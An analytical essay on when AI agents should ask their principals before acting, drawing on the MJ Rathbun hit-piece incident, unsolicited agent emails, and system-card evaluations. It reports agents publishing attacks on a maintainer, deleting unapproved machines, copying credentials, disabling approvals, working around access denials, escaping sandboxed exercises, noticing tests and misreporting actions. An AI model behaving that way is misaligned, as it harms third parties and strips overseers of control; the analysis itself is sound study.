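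Willison objected mainly that nobody reviewed the emails before they went to real people, since he took it for granted that agents would make errors. A hypothetical case gives his view some support. If a student who had learned to program in Go had sent Pike the same six paragraphs, Pike would probably have been pleased, even though he wouldn't have consented to that email either and the student couldn't have unsent it. The two cases differ on Feinberg's test because the note would have mattered to the student, while the agent sent it as its third act of the day.

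But it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the missing author and how much from the hundreds of other emails. A person who sent near-identical thanks to hundreds of strangers would annoy them too. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* also points out that Pike once helped design a program that posted computer-generated text to an online discussion group, where many readers took it for a person. People went to the group to read whatever strangers had posted, whereas the email arrived in Pike's own inbox. But unlike the email, the posts hid that a program had written them.

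### A public attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In the second case, a single post did more damage. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires any new code to involve a person who understands it. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

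In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the post accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened by AI and presented invented details as facts. The agent had looked through his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and searched the web for personal information. A maintainer can expect public criticism of a decision about code, but very little of this was about the code. Nissenbaum's theory explains why it matters that the agent used a public record of his work as evidence about his character.

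The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and that when the agent reported comments on its work, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

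If the operator's account is true, the agent had pre-approval to publish on its own blog, so an agent that looked only to its principal for permission would not have needed to ask. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, which kept their own personal data from leaking. This limited the risks to the operator but left the agent free to impose risks on everyone else, which a principal can't authorise under the argument from consent.

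Taking the post down would have undone only part of the harm, as with the allergies on the team's page, and it stayed up even after the agent apologised. The agent seems to have seen permanence as an advantage, since a second post listed among its lessons that blog posts "create permanent documentation of bad behavior". Shambaugh spent hours the same day writing a public reply. He thinks he was unusually well prepared, because he already knew how such agents worked and had removed his personal details from data brokers' sites. He worried less about people, who could look into the story, than about an employer's AI finding the post while screening a job application. The operator was to shut the agent down at his request, but he asked GitHub to keep its account to preserve a public record.

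Shambaugh also objected that nobody answered for the post. He compared it with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, whose story about the incident included quotations that AI had made up and attributed to him. The reporter apologised, the site admitted the error, and readers knew whom to blame. But at first Shambaugh had nobody to complain to about the agent's post. The agent later argued in a comment that its operator bore less responsibility because the instruction not to argue with maintainers had come after the attack. Asking the operator to confirm the post beforehand would have removed that excuse and might well have stopped the post. If the operator had wanted to attack Shambaugh, though, confirmation would only have made it clear whom to blame.

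### Suppliers, police and a security expert

Agents have continued to contact people who didn't ask to hear from them. Willison (2026) criticised an experiment in which an agent sent police a diagram so poor that they had to return it for revision. When the agent made mistakes with orders, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the orders. The suppliers had agreed to do business, but not necessarily to sort out an unsupervised agent's errors. Willison wants the people who run such experiments to stay involved in any outbound action that affects others.

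In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published two unsolicited emails from senders that described themselves as autonomous agents. He called them "vaguely coherent" and seemed more amused than annoyed. He accepted that a person might be behind them, though both read like AI to him. The first sender explained that its rules barred it from claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked, and from borrowing its operator's identity. It therefore disclosed that it was an AI, but Schneier had no named person to reply to.

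The second email described a survey of sign-up forms on a network of discussion sites. Of 257 sites that required an application, eight had added instructions meant to expose AI applicants, such as telling any bot to ignore the other questions and answer a sum. Strangers can't consent to every message in advance, but these instructions gave the sites a way to refuse AI applicants. The sender reported that it hadn't applied to any of the sites.

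Damien Charlotin, a commenter on Schneier's post, argued that agents should sometimes contact outsiders, for example to report wrongdoing or get legal advice. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models from reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative, which prevents an agent from accusing an innocent person because of a misunderstanding. But if the manager were cheating the new hire out of her wages, a rule requiring the manager's approval for every message would also let the manager stop the agent from telling the new hire.

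## What happens when the three properties disagree?

An action may or may not be hard to undo, bind the principal, or affect people who never agreed to it, which makes eight combinations. In the table below, "yes" means that a rule based on that property alone would make the agent check first. The last column gives the treatment that seems right.

| Action | Hard to undo? | Binds the principal? | Reaches people who did not agree? | What seems right |
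|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | No | No | No | Go ahead |
| Delete the only copy of a private file | Yes | No | No | Check, unless the principal named the file |
| Place a refundable order | No | Yes | No | Go ahead if the principal chose to buy and set a limit |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Yes | Yes | No | Check |
| Move a file in a shared folder | No | No | Yes | Go ahead, and tell the others |
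| Send a message disclosing a friend's illness | Yes | No | Yes | Leave the illness out |
| Hold the last refundable appointment | No | Yes | Yes | Check that the principal means to use it |
| Sign a fixed lease for a shared flat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Check, and ask the flatmates too |

The three rules agree only on the first and last rows, and none matches the last column in every row. The irreversibility rule comes closest, but it would let the agent take the last appointment without considering anyone else who needs it.

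Developers disagree about some of the middle rows. OpenAI lets a user approve file moves in the original request. According to *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Anthropic's help page on linking Claude to Gmail and other Google services, Claude asks by default before it moves a file in Google Drive. Neither company distinguishes private folders from shared ones, yet if the agent moves the seating plan out of a shared folder, a colleague may be unable to find it five minutes before the dinner. A short note saying where the file went would help that colleague more than asking the manager first.

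### When does a draft become an action?

A draft invitation on the manager's laptop has none of the three properties, so the agent may write it without asking under every rule. That is clearly right, and it makes the later check more useful because the manager can approve the actual wording.

Anthropic's help page lists drafting separately from sending. By default, Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, though in Auto mode it can do so without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky. When Anthropic added the ability to send, 9to5Google noted that Claude's Gmail connector previously could not send email. The user had to press Send, so there was no need for a rule about when Claude should ask.

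Google's guide to its Computer Use tool, which lets Gemini models operate a browser, phone or desktop, gives developers sample instructions for an agent to fill in forms and type messages, but ask before clicking "Send" or "Confirm Purchase". But one of the tool's built-in safety categories restricts agents from autonomously "sending emails, chat messages, or drafts". The mention of drafts could refer to writing a draft or to sending an existing one. Only the second reading fits the sample instructions, which let the agent type a message without asking.

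#### Drafts that other people can read

Where an agent writes a draft can matter more than whether the draft is finished. Claude can edit a Google document while its user works in the same file. The document keeps its existing sharing settings, so anyone with access may read the draft as Claude writes it.

Suppose the manager shares a planning document with the restaurant's events coordinator, and the agent drafts her reply to an offer in that document. The draft mentions that she would go up to $50 a head. If the coordinator reads this before the manager does, deleting the paragraph will restore the document, but the coordinator will still know her limit and can use it in the negotiation.

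A rule about binding acts would let the agent write in the shared document, since writing a draft doesn't accept anything. So would a rule about third parties, because the coordinator agreed to share the document and loses nothing by reading the draft. Only irreversibility gives a reason to stop. The agent can write the draft in a private file instead, without asking the manager. The shared document is fine if everyone with access will receive the finished text anyway, as when the whole team is choosing a menu together.

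#### Scheduled messages and unsend periods

Now suppose that at two in the morning the agent schedules the invitation to go out at eight. Until then nobody has received it and the manager can cancel it, as with a draft, but unlike a draft it will go out if she forgets about it. She will also be asleep for most of the six hours in which she could stop it.

A rule about reversibility would let the agent schedule the message, because everything can still be undone at that point. Under a rule about binding acts, the answer would depend on what the invitation promises. A rule about third parties could allow or forbid it, depending on whether it counts the effects at two o'clock or at eight. It seems best to treat scheduling as sending, because the message will then arrive without further action by the agent. If the manager hasn't seen the text, the agent can leave it as a draft and ask her at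 half past seven, so that the message won't go out if she doesn't reply.

Gmail's "undo send" feature works similarly on a much shorter timescale. By default, the sender has five seconds to click "Undo", which reopens the message as a draft, and can extend this period to 30 seconds (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that, the sender cannot recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

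Levine's examples are people who realize just after pressing Send that they forgot a link or misspelled a name. Five seconds may be enough for them, but a manager who isn't watching her agent won't see the unsend button. The agent could reread the message in that time, but it could do that just as well before sending. An unsend period is therefore a poor reason to treat an agent's emails as routine.

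### Typing as transmission

OpenAI tells developers that typing sensitive data into a web form "counts as transmission", even though it may look like preparation until someone clicks Submit. Sensitive data includes passwords, medical information and contact details. OpenAI usually advises that agents should not ask early, but in this case the agent has to ask before it types, and should tell the user what it will share, who will receive it and why.

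Event listeners are pieces of code that run when something happens on a web page, such as a key press. Outside companies whose scripts run on the page, including advertisers, can install listeners too. Their code can send what a visitor types to the companies' servers, even if the visitor never submits the form.

Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in *Every Keystroke You Make*, using a modified browser to visit 15,000 sites sampled from the million most popular. On 38.52% of them, third parties had installed listeners that could intercept keystrokes, and at least 3.18% of the sites sent the intercepted data to a third party's server. Companies also sent unsolicited marketing to email addresses that people had typed but never submitted. *Leaky Forms* (Senol, Acar and colleagues, 2022) found that session-recording scripts on 52 websites were collecting passwords,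 apparently by accident.

A risk of about 3% per site is small for one form, but agents can fill in many. If an agent typed a phone number into forms on 20 sites picked at random from a similar sample, there would be about a 48% chance that at least one passes keystrokes on.

Google's sample instructions could let an agent disclose private information before the user approves. They require the agent to get permission before revealing a bank account or credit card number, but to ask only after entering all the necessary information. In Google's payment example, the agent types the recipient's details and the amount, then stops before the final click. If a script on the page forwards keystrokes as the agent types, the user can still refuse the payment but can no longer keep the details private.

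A rule about binding acts doesn't cover this problem, because a half-completed form commits nobody to anything. A rule about third parties applies if the agent types a colleague's allergy, but not if it types the manager's own passport number. A rule about reversibility covers both cases, but only someone who knows about event listeners would apply it correctly, because typing a passport number and then deleting it looks reversible on the screen.

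OpenAI's rule therefore seems right for sensitive data, even though the user has to decide while looking at an empty form and may have to confirm again before the agent submits it. For the number of guests or the time of a booking, it makes more sense for the agent to fill in the form before asking.

Even opening a web page can transmit data. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who wants to know about a tax credit gives the agent a social security number and last year's income. The agent finds a page recommending an "instant" check that puts both numbers into a web address. Following the link would send them to whoever runs the site. OpenAI wants the agent to ignore the link and look for official information.

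### How refundable is a refundable order?

A refundable order binds the principal but is supposed to be reversible. How reversible it is depends on its terms.

Suppose the manager's agent orders a $600 projector from the electronics chain Best Buy so that she can show photos at the dinner. Best Buy's *Returns and Exchanges*, whose terms took effect in January 2026, gives most customers 15 days from the day they receive a product to return it. If anyone has opened the box, Best Buy keeps 15% of a projector's price in most states, which would be $90. It may refuse a scratched item, and may refuse or deduct money for one returned without all its accessories.

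The refund also takes time. Best Buy may take up to ten business days to process a mailed return, and the customer's bank may take another ten days. If the manager sent the projector back ten days after it arrived, she could easily be without her $600 for more than a month.

Other products in the same shop are harder to return. A customer can't return printer ink after opening it, and can't return a gift card or a personalised order at all. Best Buy doesn't accept televisions over 50 inches by post, so the manager would have to take one to a store or arrange a collection. Her agent could look up the procedure, but a person would have to move the television.

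To classify these purchases, an agent needs to read the return terms for each item, because knowing that the shop accepts returns isn't enough. Some of those terms depend on what people do later. If a colleague opens the projector to test it, returning it costs $90, even though the agent has done nothing since placing the order.

A refundable order also differs from a restaurant reservation with free cancellation. If the manager cancels the reservation in time, she has nothing to get back. With the projector, the shop already has her money and will inspect the projector before refunding her. She can start the return without anyone's permission, but she depends on the shop to complete it.

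A rule about reversibility would let the agent order the projector but require it to check before buying a gift card. A rule about binding acts would require a check before both purchases, and a rule about third parties would require no check, because the shop is happy to sell both items.

The right action seems to depend on what the manager asked for. If she told the agent to buy a projector for under $700, it should order one, then tell her the last day for returns and the charge for opening the box. A rule about binding acts is meant to protect her decision, and she has already made it. If she only said "make sure we can show the photos", the agent should ask, because she may prefer to borrow a projector from the office. OpenAI's guide would make the agent pause in both cases, since it requires confirmation for every financial transaction.

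#### Non-refundable tickets on their first day

Some purchases are easier to undo than their labels suggest. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket* explains that, for tickets booked at least seven days before departure, airlines must either let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold the quoted price for 24 hours without payment.

An agent that finds a cheap fare while the manager is in a meeting can therefore often secure it and let her decide that evening. It should check which of the two options the airline offers, because a hold costs her nothing but a purchase takes her money until she cancels. It also needs to tell her straight away, because a ticket that was binding but still reversible may be irreversible by the next afternoon.

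#### Refunds don't help people who missed out

A refund protects the buyer, but it doesn't help someone else who wanted the same thing while the buyer was deciding. *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes an extreme version of this problem, in which automated programs use up a stock of goods or services without ever completing a purchase.

Driving tests in Britain show how the problem can arise without bad intent. Learners who weren't ready often cancelled at the last moment, too late for many others to take the appointment, so some appointments went unused. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency responded by raising the notice required for a refund from 3 to 10 working days (*New rule for driving test changes and cancellations to reduce waiting times*, 2025). About 60,000 appointments were also wasted in 2024 because people didn't turn up, which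 is as many tests as 45 full-time examiners could conduct in a year.

Suppose a learner driver asks an agent to find a driving test before the summer. The agent books the last appointment in June because cancelling is free, even though the learner may not be ready. The learner cancels two weeks before the test and gets the whole fee back. Meanwhile, someone who was ready in June saw no June appointments left and booked one for September. There is no waiting list, according to *Change driving test* on the British government's website, so the cancelled appointment doesn't automatically go to that person but to whoever happens to look at the right time.

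The agent might not even be able to cancel the test. According to the government's *Cancel your driving test*, learners must cancel car tests themselves rather than have their instructors do it. If this rule also applies to AI agents, an agent could book a test that only the learner could cancel.

If only reversibility mattered, the agent could book the appointment without asking the learner. Under a rule about binding acts, it would have to ask, because the learner's fee is at stake. It would also have to ask under a rule about third parties, though the learner can't speak for everyone else who wants a test in June. The agent should book only if the learner intends to take the test, and should remind the learner to cancel as soon as that changes. Cancelling can be worthwhile even after the refund deadline, because the appointment may go to another learner who needs a new one because their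 examiner has fallen ill.

### One reader or many?

It is tempting to treat private messages as less serious than public posts because fewer people read them. But one reader can be enough.

Suppose a friend on the manager's team has told her that he is having treatment for cancer and will miss the dinner. Another colleague emails to ask why he isn't on the guest list. The manager has told the agent to answer questions about the dinner, and the agent, which can search her mailbox, replies that he is having cancer treatment. The colleague can't forget this, and could forward the email to the whole department.

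A rule about binding acts would let the agent send this reply, because it doesn't commit the manager to anything. Rules about reversibility and effects on third parties would require the agent to check with her first. Checking would be better than sending the reply, because she would probably notice the mistake. But the illness isn't hers, so her approval wouldn't be enough to justify disclosing it. The agent doesn't need to ask her at all, since it can answer the question with "He can't make it this time."

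Suppose the agent instead publishes the reason on the team's public page at three in the morning and removes the post a minute later. If nobody opened the page and no search engine copied it, the friend has lost nothing. The email to one colleague did more harm, even though anyone could have read the post.

This doesn't make public posts safe, because the agent has to decide before it knows who will look. A colleague who has asked a question will almost certainly read the answer, whereas a page with ten visitors a day has less than a 1% chance of a visit in any particular minute. But if the agent doesn't notice its mistake, the page will get about 300 visits in a month. Subscribers might also get an email as soon as the post appears. The agent that deleted its post in time was lucky, and under a sensible rule it would still have had to check.

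The number of readers also matters less than who they are. The friend might not care whether a hundred strangers know he is ill, but he might care very much if his next employer does.

#### Messages nobody asked for

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec bars an agent from messaging a user's colleague unless the user's instructions call for it. The ban makes no exception for messages that are short, friendly or easy to retract, so it doesn't depend on any of the three properties.

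The reply about the friend's illness would satisfy this rule, because the manager told the agent to answer questions about the dinner. An unrequested "I hope you two can sort things out" would break it, although it would probably do much less damage. The rule limits whom the agent may contact on its own initiative, but the agent also needs rules about what it may reveal once it has a reason to write.

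Despite the ban, OpenAI lets the agent pursue goals that the user's instructions state or logically require. An agent arranging a dinner for twelve must tell the guests when it is, but the task would not require it to write to two of them about an old quarrel, even if the quarrel could spoil the evening.

### The same push to two repositories

With emails and posts, the wording and the tool usually change along with the audience. Programming offers a cleaner comparison. A programmer's agent can push exactly the same code, with much the same command, to a private repository that only the team can open or to a public one that anyone can copy. (A repository is the place where a project keeps its code.)

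Claude Code's automatic reviewer now checks for this difference. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the reviewer finds out whether the destination is public, private or trusted before it lets a push run. Anthropic also describes an incident from its own offices in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do next. The public site was a reasonable substitute for getting the file uploaded, but it would have given the report to a different set of readers.

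All three rules would let the agent push to the private repository. The team can reverse the change, the push commits the programmer to nothing, and the other programmers agreed to share their work when they joined the project. The reversibility rule gives the agent a strong reason to stop before pushing to the public repository, because strangers may copy the code before anyone takes it down. A rule about binding acts would usually allow that push, although a public project's licence may permit strangers to reuse the code.

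Thousands of people could read the leaked code, but reading it doesn't harm them, so the leak's reach is a weaker reason to treat it as consequential than one might expect. The leak harms the company that owns the code, which may be the agent's principal rather than a third party. If the code also contained customers' records, the leak could harm those customers too.

Anthropic goes further than requiring a check. Its reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. That seems right for secrets, which are useless once they leak, but it may be excessive for a programmer who publishes open-source software every day and has already said where the code should go.

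A push to a private repository can also become a leak later. Suppose the agent pushes a file that contains a password, then notices and deletes the password in the next change. Version control keeps the earlier copy so that the team can undo the agent's edits, but this also makes the password harder to remove. If the company makes the repository public a year later, anyone can find the password in its history.

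### Has the power to undo left the principal's hands?

Most of these verdicts fit the proposal that an agent should check before taking an action its principal can't undo alone. The manager can change or delete the invitation herself while it is a draft, but once her colleagues have received it, they decide whether to keep it, ignore it or pass it on.

Under the proposal, commitments and messages should be treated similarly because both give someone else control. The restaurant may release the manager from her promise, and a colleague may agree to delete her email, but she can't make either of them do it.

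A good place for the agent to pause is just before the manager would need somebody else's help to undo what it has done. When the agent is filling in a harmless booking form, that point is the final click, but if the form asks for a passport number, it may be the first keystroke of that number. The manager can cancel a message scheduled for eight in the morning until it is sent, but if she is asleep until then, she has no practical chance to cancel it once the agent has scheduled it.

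Refundable orders fit if someone can lose only part of their control. Best Buy has the manager's $600, but its return policy says when it will refund customers, so she keeps most of her control. She has lost some, since the store can refuse a scratched projector, and she loses the rest when the return period ends. The two repositories also fit, because code pushed to the private one stays with people at the same company, while code pushed to the public one may end up on strangers' computers.

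#### When nobody has the power

The proposal gives the wrong answer about deleting the only copy of a private file. When the agent erases the manager's budget, the power to undo the deletion doesn't pass to a counterparty or reader, because nobody can undo it.

A defender could reword the proposal so that the agent checks whenever the principal would lose the power to undo an action, even if nobody else gains it. This covers the budget, but it turns the proposal into a version of the reversibility rule in which an action counts as reversible only if the principal can undo it without anyone's consent. That version still improves on the ordinary rule, which can overlook a promise because the restaurant might agree to cancel it, but it is no longer a new idea that unites the three properties.

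Either version also covers too many actions. Once sent, "Thanks, see you on Thursday" is as far out of the manager's control as the email about her friend's illness. Most people would let an agent send the first email without asking, so the proposal needs a way to measure how much the lost power matters.

#### When undoing doesn't put things right

The last refundable appointment raises a different problem. The learner can cancel the June test at any time and, with enough notice, recover the whole fee. Because the learner can always undo the booking, the proposal would let the agent go ahead. But the option to cancel doesn't help the person who had to wait until September, who didn't know about it, couldn't use it and had no say in when the learner would.

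The seating plan is a milder example. The manager can put the file back at any time, but that doesn't help a colleague who needed it an hour ago. The proposal does call for a check in the cases of the illness and the shared flat, but only because the manager can't take back her email or get out of her lease. That gives her no reason to consult her friend or her flatmates.

An action can wrong someone even if it leaves nothing to undo. Suppose a colleague accidentally leaves a private diary in the team's shared folder, and a manager's agent reads it to find out which evenings the colleague is free. The agent changes no files, sends no messages and keeps no notes. The manager has lost no power of any kind, and there is no earlier state to restore, but the colleague would be right to be angry with her.

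One could say that the colleague has lost control over who reads the diary. The proposal would then have to cover everyone's power, so that an agent would need permission before taking away anyone's control over their own affairs. That would explain the diary, the June appointment and the email about the illness. However, the permission would have to come from the colleague, the other learner and the friend, and the agent can't get it by checking with the principal.

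## Do models keep to the line, and do human approvals help?

A rule that an agent should check with its principal works only if the agent stops at the right moments and the principal reads the request before approving it. OpenAI and Anthropic have measured both, mostly on their own products. Their models nearly always ask before an obvious payment or an important email, but they do worse when it is unclear whether the user has already given permission. In Anthropic's largest experiment, people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

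### How often do models ask?

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web, run programs and read a user's connected files. OpenAI trained it to ask before finalising actions such as purchases and emails. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked in 91.0% of the test cases that called for confirmation. OpenAI considers this an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors. For critical actions, the agent asked in 100.0% of cases involving payments or changes to permissions, such as who may edit a shared document, and in 99.9% of cases involving high-stakes messages.

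As well as using confirmations, OpenAI made the agent pause on sensitive sites, such as email or bank accounts, if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave similar scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship at the time: 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general. The four earlier models in the comparison scored 0.91 to 0.94 for confirmations in general and at least 0.98 on the other two measures, so the scores had changed little over several generations. Even so, if ordinary purchases were like those in the test, a user whose agent bought something every week would have about one unconfirmed purchase a year.

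Scores like these don't measure how often an agent interrupts for no reason, so an agent that asked before every click would get full marks. OpenAI does treat asking for permission when the task is already clear as a fault, and describes it as a way of avoiding the task. But it used such cases to test how well another model could detect the behaviour, not to count how often it happens.

### Overwriting the user's work

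GPT-5.6 Sol did noticeably worse on a test of data loss. OpenAI planted a user's changes and data in workspaces, gave the model challenging tasks there, and checked whether it overwrote them. Sol scored 0.83 for leaving them alone, but only 0.44 for both leaving them alone and completing the task correctly. The combined score is useful because an agent that did nothing would never overwrite anything. In 100 attempts, about 17 would damage the user's work, 39 would spare it but fail the task, and 44 would succeed at both.

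GPT-5.5, the previous model, scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites and the same 0.44 on the combined measure. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without those instructions. Removing them may explain some of the decline.

The 0.98 for payments measures whether the model paused, while the 0.83 for overwriting measures whether the user's work survived a task that OpenAI had designed to endanger it. The two scores aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Sol was eight times as likely to destroy data as to pay without asking.

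A rule about payments may still be easier for a model to follow than a rule about reversibility. A payment usually has a recognisable last step, such as a button marked "Place order", and OpenAI's confirmation policy names payments as a category. Nothing similar marks the moment when an edit becomes destructive. Saving a file is routine if the agent wrote everything in it, but destructive if the user added a paragraph five minutes ago and the agent saves over it. The agent can tell the difference only if it notices the new paragraph.

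### Doing more than the user asked

OpenAI decided in advance which mistakes to look for in these tests. To find others, it had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue past coding sessions by its own employees from the same point. Another AI model simulated the results of the models' commands, and a monitoring model rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

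Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' real use of the model.

In one real session, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved changes might be gone. In another session, a job couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched for stored login credentials, copied them to a different machine and restarted the job, although the user had only asked it to keep the work running.

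OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to treating anything the user has not explicitly ruled out as allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence contributed, and it observed that instructions stressing persistence could make the problem worse. It advises users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long tasks.

A model can do well on confirmation tests and still cause serious damage, as the virtual machine case shows. The user had given clear approval by naming exactly what to delete, but Sol applied that approval to machines the user hadn't mentioned. Requiring confirmation for deletions doesn't help much if the agent treats approval for one deletion as permission for another.

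### Did GPT-6 Astra do better?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in simulated workplaces, where the model used email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, easily confused files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default. The figures below are percentages, and lower is better.

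| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
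| Overall | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions by four-fifths. Astra needed it much less, presumably because OpenAI had trained the model to take care before consequential actions. OpenAI built the tasks to invite mistakes, so these are not everyday failure rates.

The results also suggest that data loss may not be the harder problem. Without the policy, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was about 13 times its rate of destructive actions. The most likely explanation is that the two tests were difficult in different ways. The model had to notice a user's paragraph to avoid overwriting it, but to avoid an unauthorised purchase it had to work out whether the user had agreed to that purchase. A model can get this wrong even when it recognises that it is making a purchase. With the policy in place, nearly all of Astra's remaining failures involved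 spending, disclosing or sending.

On what may be a related benchmark, OpenAI found that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so the Claude model's rate was a little under half of Sol's. But the benchmark was OpenAI's own, and the company used it to test Astra during training.

Anthropic reported that, in its tests, Claude Mythos 5 also sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic analysed the model's internal workings and found signs that it recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them. If so, teaching models to recognise which actions cross the line won't always be enough to stop them from taking those actions.

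#### Coding sessions

OpenAI repeated its simulation of employees' coding sessions with 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, about one per 740. Milder flags were much more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

In one of these simulations, the user wanted an hourly helper that would watch for failed code checks, fix them and merge the changes once they met certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. The user had asked for a helper that could work unattended, but this didn't require turning off every safeguard.

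Astra may have done better partly because it recognised some of the simulations. OpenAI found signs of this in Astra's written reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Recognising the test is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

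#### What happens after a refusal?

In tests that began just after a workplace system had denied access or shown a warning, OpenAI found that Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations. In tests that began after an automated reviewer had rejected a specific action, Sol tried to get around the decision in only 5% of attempts, usually by trying much the same thing again, and Astra never did. One possible reason for the difference is that the reviewer's message included an instruction not to attempt anything similar, while an "access denied" error does not.

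Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found that explicit limits helped. OpenAI reports that the institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it.

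Astra often asked the user for permission in these exercises (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). A test that checked only whether the agent asked would have missed this. The institute isn't sure how Astra would behave in a real setting, because the model often considered that the environment might be simulated.

#### Permissions that change during a task

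An agent that works for days has to keep track of what its user currently allows. OpenAI tested this with dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra. It changed the situation partway through 49 tasks, for example by withdrawing a permission. The dots adapted correctly in 45, including all 17 in which a permission had explicitly changed.

They did worse when nobody told them that the limits had changed. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks with different limits, which they had to work out from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. With five tasks between the first and the last, dots went moderately beyond their limits in 8.6% of samples, for instance by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, they did so in 19.7%. None of these cases had severe consequences, but a user may not realise that an agent is still relying on an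 approval given days earlier.

#### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Newer models don't always do better. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reported that it had also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Inaccurate disclosure leaves users less chance of reversing an unauthorised action in time. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

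### Do people read what they approve?

An agent that always asks for permission still depends on someone to give a sensible answer. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve individual actions by reflex. That may be right, but the percentages alone don't show it. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them could have been correct. A plan also gives a programmer more to object to, including matters of taste.

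Anthropic found that 62% of users had reduced the requests they saw, either by using a mode that skips permission checks or by telling Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. These are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Confirmations can't protect users from actions they are no longer asked about, and some users may have turned them off because they were asked about so many harmless actions.

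#### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

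Anthropic also gave the number of commands on which the testers and the reviewer disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands. The reviewer alone stopped 937, and the human testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed.

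The testers became less careful as requests accumulated. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early on.

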